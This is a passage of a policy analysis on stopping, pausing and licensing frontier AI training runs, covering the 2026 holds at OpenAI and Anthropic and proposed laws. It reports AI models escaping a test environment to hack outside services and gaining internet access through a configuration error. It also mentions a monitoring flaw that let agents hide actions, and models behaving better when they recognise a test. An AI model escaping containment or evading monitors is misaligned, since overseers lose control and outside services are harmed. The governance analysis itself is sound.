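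OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk goes further than its framework. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company will also stop training if the evidence falls short of its standard. That is closer to a gate within training, although the news report mentions no compute threshold at which a check is required.

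### What a stopped run leaves behind

Stopping a training run leaves its weights on disk. They are as capable a year later as on the day of the stop, and they may become more dangerous as people develop better tools for using them. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, ends the chain reaction and puts the plant in a state that engineers have analysed in advance. The fuel still needs cooling, but its heat declines on a known curve, from about 7% of the earlier power at shutdown to about 0.5% a day later.

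Those weights may also lack safety training, so a thief could get a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the company stopped the run because the model was learning to cheat or escape, the latest checkpoint contains that behaviour.

This affects the decision to stop. Let R be the expected harm from a stopped model, through theft or misuse. Stopping no longer reduces the harm to zero, so continuing pays if

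V − H > (1 − f) × C − R

With R at 0.2, the limit at 80% rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Poor security thus makes a company less willing to stop, because stopping adds less safety. A company that wants its stop criteria to work has to protect stored checkpoints about as well as running models, which means cutting network access, requiring two people to open the files, and recording every copy.

Deleting the checkpoints would remove most of the risk if nobody has already copied them, but investigators may need them to find the cause. The company can also resume training from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. If a run stops at 80% and the fault began after 60%, resuming from the 60% checkpoint means repeating a fifth of the run, at a cost of $112 million. The company then still has to pay for 40% of the training, and the largest harm it would accept falls from 1.1 to 0.9.

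## The training holds of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI held back frontier training three times and Anthropic did so once. The holds lasted from less than two weeks to at least six weeks. In every case, the company developing the model also decided when work could continue.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI explained on 18 August that it had soon restored code execution in a more restricted form. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

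For two weeks, the company also stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time, staff isolated the research environments more tightly, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the work. Other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI gave mixed explanations of the cause. In its August statement, it said the July incident and early evidence about Astra, its next model, had made the work more urgent. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was tightening its standards more broadly as models became more capable. That may be true of the safeguards, but the pause itself looks like a reaction. The first restrictions came immediately after the hack, and in September OpenAI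 described the two-week pause as following it.

OpenAI did not say who ordered the two-week pause or what conditions had to be met to end it. The public learned of the pause only after it was over, so outsiders could not check the result against conditions stated in advance. OpenAI had also not yet published its full technical report on the hack, which made the new safeguards difficult to judge, according to Fortune.

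The company mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the lost training time, which was probably the larger expense. In the earlier example of a $560 million run, a two-week pause cost $32 million to $98 million.

### Astra and the largest planned run

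OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous cyber capabilities in early August. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in this area if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks that use them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

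OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". On 7 August, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls now required for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger encryption and protection for the weights. OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of these workloads were still paused, and staff were moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

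On 1 September, OpenAI made a firmer second assessment, concluding that Astra met the Critical threshold. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also took over a computer when a hardened browser on it opened a single web file.

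The Astra restrictions had a firmer basis than the two-week pause because a written policy required them. Axios reported that the policy obliged OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The policy had existed since 2023, so the company did not have to write a rule while a valuable model was on hold. OpenAI still had to enforce the policy on itself, and The Next Web doubted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that the slowdown would last under commercial pressure.

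OpenAI also held back its largest planned frontier RL run, which on 18 August was still waiting for evidence from smaller runs. On 1 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run", almost certainly the same one, on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It did not say when the hold began, so the total length is unknown.

The August statement describes the run as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but according to the September statement, OpenAI had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". If training had already started, the company was interrupting a run, not deciding whether to launch one.

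The condition for proceeding also seems to have shifted. In August OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, but in September it attributed the longer hold to setting higher standards for the training environment. It also published some alignment results that day. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July hack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

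This is useful evidence because it repeats a situation in which models had misbehaved. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the results concern Astra, while the held runs were meant to train future versions of it. OpenAI did not say which results led it to proceed, or what result would have kept the run on hold.

The company also restarted the large run while it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. A company releasing runs in order of risk would normally start with the small ones. Perhaps engineers had upgraded the large run's environment first.

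### The stop in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and announced the stop later that month. RL training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of at most 11 days.

The incident suggests that OpenAI had lifted its August holds too early or checked the wrong things. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету* that after July the company had removed many of the connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for collecting measurements, keeping logs and checking identities. Each remaining connection was a possible way out. A reviewer who asked for proof that no route existed would have had to refuse the run or accept a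 weaker claim.

When OpenAI restarted training in October, it began requiring frontier models to train offline. It intends to keep this rule until it is satisfied that its safeguards can prevent unauthorized actions online. The company also says it fixed the flaws its containment tests exposed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the most advanced models also resumed.

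BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) names only the company as having decided to stop and restart training, and gives no cost. At the daily rates in the earlier example, an 11-day stop would cost between $25 million and $77 million. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases and vetoes during the stop, three days before RL training resumed.

Outsiders could verify one part of the work. While testing its containment, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and reported it to the developers, who released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This shows that the testing was serious enough to find a real flaw in other people's software, but not that OpenAI found every flaw in its own.

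METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October. The review also took place before the September incident, so it did not assess the restart. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed.

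### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Axios reported that Anthropic said it did not need one because its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for it. By November, Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security standards were not high enough for its next generation of models. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

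Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. The main aims were to protect the new model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off pretraining, RL and running models and onto alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They are fixing vulnerabilities, building highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning up training data and RL environments, and replacing outside software with their own.

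Most of this is easier to do before pretraining. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, so the finished model should arrive less than six weeks late.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer to start pretraining "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but Amodei did not define satisfactory progress. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because the misuse-detection software was not good enough, and had limited employees' use of one model while it improved the monitoring. Some coverage, including Johnson's, does not distinguish these holds on existing models from the pretraining delay, which postpones the creation of a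 new one.

Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the delay. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost about $202 million, or about $89 million if staff could move most of them to other work. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one is some evidence against the idea that a company's shares always fall when it delays training.

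Outsiders may be able to check this hold more easily than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. They could presumably find out whether a large pretraining run had started and whether staff had changed jobs. But to judge whether the company was right to start in January, they would also need to know what standard it was trying to meet.

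### Whether Anthropic's delay is real

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, which would make the pause much less impressive. Anthropic would then need its chips for the later stages of training anyway, and could describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as a safety measure.

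Three other commenters replied. RogerDearnaley pointed to the company's other expensive steps, especially moving researchers to safety work. Jacob Young expected somebody to blow the whistle on a false pause. Afterimage thought Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for very little gain, though he made an exception for a company that believed it was within months of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

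The transfer of staff is the best of these replies, because a company filling a natural gap would have little reason to take more than 100 people off the work that makes its models more capable. Relying on a whistleblower would be harder, since few employees might know the original schedule, and those who did could honestly disagree about whether a date had been firm. The replies make it likely that Anthropic changed its plans, but they don't establish that it gave up six weeks. The original schedule and the chip bookings would settle most of the question, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see them.

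Even a real delay can make little difference. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The number is small largely because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can use the methods it develops during the delay when the run starts.

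This result is damaging if the delay was meant to slow AI progress, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to begin the run with better security and alignment. For example, halving the chance that somebody steals the weights would make the delay worthwhile even if the dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. The forecast does not measure this benefit, and Anthropic has published nothing that would let anyone else measure it.

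### The 14-day wait

Anthropic describes its other new measure, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants legislation to require, but he thinks even two weeks will give researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

The wait could slow progress more than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new frontier model. According to Lifland, if Anthropic continues the practice while AI increasingly automates AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He also values the wait as practice for longer ones.

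*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate roughly matches Lifland's but is not independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model.

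In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated more simply that six waits of 14 days would gain the company 84 days, if six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost control and nothing useful happened during the waits. He considered both assumptions generous and the offer hopelessly inadequate. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

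RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with another calculation. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the most careful company reaches powerful AI first and 60% if a competitor does. The careful company would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points if it stopped while the others continued.

The argument depends on whether a company's decision to stop would change what its competitors do. Suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that p is the chance that stopping alone would bring one about. Stopping is then better if

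0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

which requires p to be above about 57%. Somebody who thinks the careful company has only a 65% chance of success needs p to be above just 14%. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about stopping alone. A company also has an obvious interest in believing that it is the careful one.

A launch gate usually requires a company only to accept a delay of some weeks. The four holds are better evidence about whether companies will do that than about whether they would stop competing.

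### Gates and reactions

Only Anthropic's delay was clearly a launch gate, because it came before the run began and did not depend on anything having gone wrong.

| Hold | Had the run begun? | Main cause | Type of hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | Yes | July incident | Reaction |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Unclear | July incident and Astra's capabilities | Mixed |
| OpenAI's September stop | Yes | September incident | Reaction |
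| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | The company's own higher standard | Launch gate |

OpenAI's hold on its largest run resembled a launch gate because the company wanted evidence from smaller runs before it proceeded. But it imposed the hold after an accident and might not have asked for that evidence otherwise. The Astra restrictions were closer to a standing rule because the framework had tied them to a capability level years before. They worked as a gate on each activity, which had to meet the new controls before it could resume. The 14-day wait is a hold point after training.

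Even Anthropic's delay lacks much of what would make a gate dependable. The company raised its standard shortly before the run was due, has not published the new standard, and will judge for itself whether it has met it. All of OpenAI's restarts had the same weakness. DOE's authorizing official chooses who verifies a contractor's pre-start repairs, whereas outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its repairs.

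A company has good reasons to set its own restart condition at first. Its engineers know the system best, and after an incident they need to act within hours. Publishing a detailed list of weaknesses before repairing them could also help attackers. But these reasons justify only a delay in publication. OpenAI could have shown a confidential list to an outside reviewer in August and had them confirm the repairs before the large run restarted. A reviewer without a stake in the schedule might have questioned the remaining internet connections.

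The holds show that companies can stop voluntarily despite competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted or postponed valuable work while their rivals continued, and OpenAI did so again within a month of restarting its largest run. The longest hold of known length was the only one that came before training, when Anthropic had not yet spent the money for the run. This fits the earlier argument that waiting is easier before launch, but four cases at two companies are too few to establish it.

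The holds are weaker evidence that a company would abandon a run. OpenAI resumed the work after all three of its holds, and Anthropic planned from the start to begin in January. Accepting a delay with a likely end is much easier than giving up a model altogether. Anthropic will face a harder choice if its security work is unfinished in January, because it would then have to extend the delay without knowing for how long.

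## Approval by governments and other outside bodies

The companies themselves decided when the holds of 2026 began and ended. A law could take away part of that decision by involving an outside body before training starts. That body's role could range from being told about a run to forbidding it.

Under the least demanding arrangement, the company must notify the government of a planned run but may start at once. A stricter rule also requires the company to submit a risk assessment. Officials can read it and ask questions, but the company does not have to wait for them before starting the run.

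If a regulator has a right to object, the company must wait, but only for a set time. American drug companies, for example, must send the Food and Drug Administration their plans before first testing a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency has imposed a hold. The most demanding arrangement is a licence, without which training is illegal. Similarly, a new nuclear plant may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made a required finding.

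The difference between a right to object and a licensing requirement matters most when the regulator does nothing. Training can then go ahead if the regulator only has a right to object, but not if the run needs a licence.

### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the company knows that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, companies should estimate a model's compute before a large pretraining run, so the two weeks can begin before training does. The company does not have to wait for a reply. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example passes 10^25 FLOP in about four days, well before a notice sent on the last permitted day. The Commission's strongest powers apply to the market, where it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

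Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, but none of them sets conditions for starting a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

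SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A company that voluntarily wrote a launch gate into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it, at least until it published a revision. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the gate out.

No U.S. federal statute covers approval of large AI training runs. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, earlier drafts had said 90 days, and the final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

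The office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu called this awkward and proposed a law requiring a reliable way to shut models down. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wants Congress to replace such improvised powers with a statute as soon as possible. A statute could at least specify in advance what a company has to show and where it can appeal.

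### Two earlier attempts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any planned or ongoing training of a model above 10^26 FLOP, how they were protecting the run and the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering runs planned for the next six months, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order required only notice and gave officials no power to stop a run.

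California's SB 1047 came closer to a launch gate. The state legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- build the means to shut it down completely;
- write a safety protocol, including its tests and the conditions for a full shutdown;
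- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, and send the state's attorney general a copy.

This covers much of what a launch file should contain, including stop criteria written before training starts. But nobody outside the company had to find the protocol adequate. The attorney general could sue a developer that failed in its duties, but the suit would often have come after training had begun.

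Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over this one. Those later bills also dropped the duties that applied before training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish safety frameworks, but that consensus leaves open whether anyone may refuse a company permission to train a model.

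### Proposals to license training

OpenAI once supported licensing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license any effort above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show governments what companies were building, and ways to enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement method was licensing, which could apply to releasing a frontier model or to developing one.

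A regulator could license either the developer or the run. A licence for the developer would show that the company is competent and has secure buildings, and one review could cover a year of work. But it would not show whether the next run has a sound forecast or a tested sandbox. A licence for the run would cover those but would need a new review each time. The NRC uses both kinds of licence at nuclear reactors, licensing the plant and the people who operate its controls.

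Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that companies with the largest AI projects should need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and that the regulator should keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador expected difficulty in stopping companies from deploying without permission, deciding what to require of a model, making tests reliable, sparing harmless models the full procedure, and keeping costs down. Most of these problems are worse before training, because the regulator has no model to test.

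Belfield's plan, which moves from notice to risk assessments and only later to prior approval, addresses part of this. Regulators would read several years of assessments before they had to refuse one, and would learn which forecasts had been accurate. But this takes time. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so if the first two stages lasted three years, runs would be about 125 times as large by the end of them.

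### The plans of late 2026

Most recent bills that involve approval would require it at release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would keep an advanced system out of interstate commerce until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that, a year later, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

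In the House, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July version defines a frontier model by a total of 10^26 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, which rules out the simplest way to avoid the threshold by splitting a run. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but the framework need not explain how it decides whether to train one. A newly covered developer gets at least 90 days to publish, so it could finish a 39-day training run first.

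The Secretary of Commerce would have one power that applies to training. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

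This allows a run to be stopped in an emergency but doesn't require approval before it starts. The burden of proof stays with the person who wants to stop, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. It might not apply to a first pretraining run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no such model exists before the run. RL on a pretrained model already above the threshold would be easier to stop.

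A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day for each violation. Suppose an order arrived with 23 days left in the earlier $560 million RL run. If the company finished the run anyway, it would pay up to $230 million in penalties for a single violation and another $112 million for computing. The model would be worth $728 million, so the fine alone might not stop the company. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives would presumably take more seriously.

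By December, Congress had three substantial proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licence, but only for release, so a company could train any model before seeking permission.

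Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input, so CAISI could restrict training runs without approving each one.

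*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the draft's emergency authority as "targeted" and reserved for serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would become about 11 times as large during that wait.

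A bill modeled on the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require much less. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. This would give the government better information but no authority over any training run.

During the year, Anthropic's position expanded from government power to block deployment to include power to block training. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, although for a long time they had felt like all that was possible. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In November, Amodei also called for a power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.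 A power to block does not by itself require a company to wait for an answer, so the plan would become a launch gate only if the law also said how long before a run the company must submit its assessment.

OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Its June 2026 plan included an evaluator that could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In another post, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work it could not safeguard, and it cited a mandatory alignment evaluation before Astra's wider internal use, but both leave the decision with the company.

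A shared threshold would gate further development, and so in effect training. But a developer usually learns it has passed a threshold by testing a model that already exists. To stop before reaching the threshold, it would have to forecast the result of each run and leave a margin for error. Someone outside the company would also have to judge its safeguards, or the shared threshold would add little to the company's own policy.

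| Law or plan | What the outsider can do | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Receive notice; restrict or withdraw a model | Nothing before training |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Receive reports; penalize violations | Nothing before training |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Receive notice of planned runs | Nothing |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Receive the protocol; sue | Training, until the developer has prepared |
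| *Certified Safe* | Grant or refuse a licence | Training, then release |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a dangerous model's development or use | Nothing, unless an order is in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Test, set limits, block | Internal use and release |
| MONITOR Act | Grant or refuse a licence | Release |
| Amodei's November plan | Block risky training | Training, if the government acts in time |
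| OpenAI's thresholds | Not settled | Development beyond each threshold |

### Would the companies write their own rules?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase can refer to the worry that established companies might support rules that keep smaller rivals out, or to the worry that they might shape the rules until these no longer restrain anyone.

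The first worry is more serious for small runs than for large ones. If a company spent $5 million preparing its case and satisfying reviewers, that would equal a quarter of the cost of a $20 million run, but less than 3% of the $187 million cost of the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. A rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP would not apply to the smaller run. It could still hurt a company about to cross that threshold for the first time, though if the company can afford the chips, it can probably afford the review.

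The second worry has better evidence behind it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Four months before the draft was published, Anthropic had called for a government power to block deployment, and a month after it was published, Amodei called for a power over training. It is hard to know which of these positions the company would defend in a negotiation.

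Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. Having the government set the standards is a good approach, but the companies would still know more than the officials who write them.

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the government. A developer that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one, so the July version tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on the assessors' independence. An assessor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to look for problems,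 though it may also lead them to report many minor ones.

### Reviewers and deadlines

Licensing works only if the people reviewing applications are competent. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that OpenAI's June plan relied on threshold definitions and assessor institutions, and that most of what the plan needed to work did not yet exist.

The reviews would need a fairly small staff. Suppose six companies each launch two frontier runs a year, and each run has a launch review and three hold points. That makes 48 reviews a year. If each takes five people three weeks, the total is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time reviewers. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost $8 million, or about $670,000 per run. Application fees could cover this, much as the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

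Finding the 16 people is harder than paying them. They have to understand frontier training but not own shares in the companies or hope to work there soon. The SAFE draft's evaluators would at least learn how a particular company works and see problems before the regulator received the formal file. They might also adopt the company's views, so the regulator should rotate them and have someone else make the decision.

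When reviewers have only a right to object before a deadline, even good reviewers can run out of time and approve a run by default. Suppose companies propose 100 runs, ten of them fatally flawed, and a full review would catch six of the ten. If reviewers don't finish 20 of the files in time, and those 20 are a random sample, two will be flawed on average, and default approval will let through about one that a full review would have caught.

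But the unfinished files will tend to be the difficult ones. If five of the 20 are flawed, default approval lets through three that the reviewers would have caught. Making all 20 companies wait another two weeks would cost about $590 million, at $2.1 million a day per company for chips that are partly in use elsewhere. That is just under $200 million for each flawed run caught, compared with about $490 million if the files were a random sample. Whether this is worth paying depends on how bad a flawed run would be, but it is too much for ordinary backlogs.

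A sensible rule would allow the regulator one extension if it names the unanswered question in writing. If the regulator is still silent when the extension ends, that would count as refusal until the question is answered. If it has no specific question, it would have to let the run begin on time. Companies could also submit their plans while still preparing the cluster, so that most of the review would not delay training. They would then have to report anything that changed before the launch.

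### Rivals abroad and agreements at home

An American licence would not bind a Chinese company training in China. If the review takes three weeks and a company launches two runs a year, the company loses at most six weeks a year, about what Anthropic gave up voluntarily in November. Much of that time would overlap with preparation. Competition from abroad is therefore a weak argument against a short review, but a much stronger one against refusal, because a foreign rival could launch the run that the regulator had stopped.

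Countries can regulate models sold in their markets wherever the training took place, as the EU does, but this would not affect a government that trains a model for its own intelligence service. Belfield proposed instead that a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. That works as long as the chips come from a few suppliers who cooperate.

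Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training. Verification is central because the parties do not trust each other. The agreement would halt dangerous advances altogether, so it is closer to a compute cap than to a gate. A less ambitious treaty could have each country license its own runs and let the other check that it does, but the countries would still need to detect concealed runs.

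Even without a treaty, a national gate that checks security can help a country compete. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, a rival gets a model that the company paid to train.

Joint rules among companies raise a different legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If several developers agreed that none would train beyond a threshold until all had better monitoring, a court might treat the agreement as a safety standard or as an agreement to limit output. OpenAI's shared thresholds would face this risk if the companies enforced them among themselves.

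A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and not its competitors. Antitrust risk is therefore more a reason for the government to run the gate than a reason to have no gate. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law. They should share the details of planned runs only with the regulator, since rivals who exchanged launch dates and cluster sizes could use them to coordinate for other purposes.

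### Runs that nobody declares

A company could avoid every rule in this section by keeping its training run secret, but a large cluster would be difficult to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw some 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Chip sales, grid connections and satellite images would all reveal a cluster of that size. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw only 14 megawatts, but it would take more than a year to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

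A developer could also hide a training run by renting chips. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. Congress could adopt this requirement before creating a licensing system, because it doesn't depend on one.

An undeclared run is harder to detect on a cluster the government already knows about. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take 94 million chip-hours. That is 11% of the 876 million chip-hours a company with 100,000 chips has in a year, but only about 1% for a company with a million chips, where the run could go unnoticed among experiments and customer traffic. Inspectors would need to see individual job records that the company could not alter. Resident evaluators and protected whistleblowers would make concealment even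 riskier.

A gate at release can also help enforce the gate before training. If a regulator requires the full training record before approving a model for sale, a company could not easily sell a model from an undeclared run. It could still use the model for its own research. The SAFE draft's tests before internal use would cover this case, but only if the company told the evaluators about the model.
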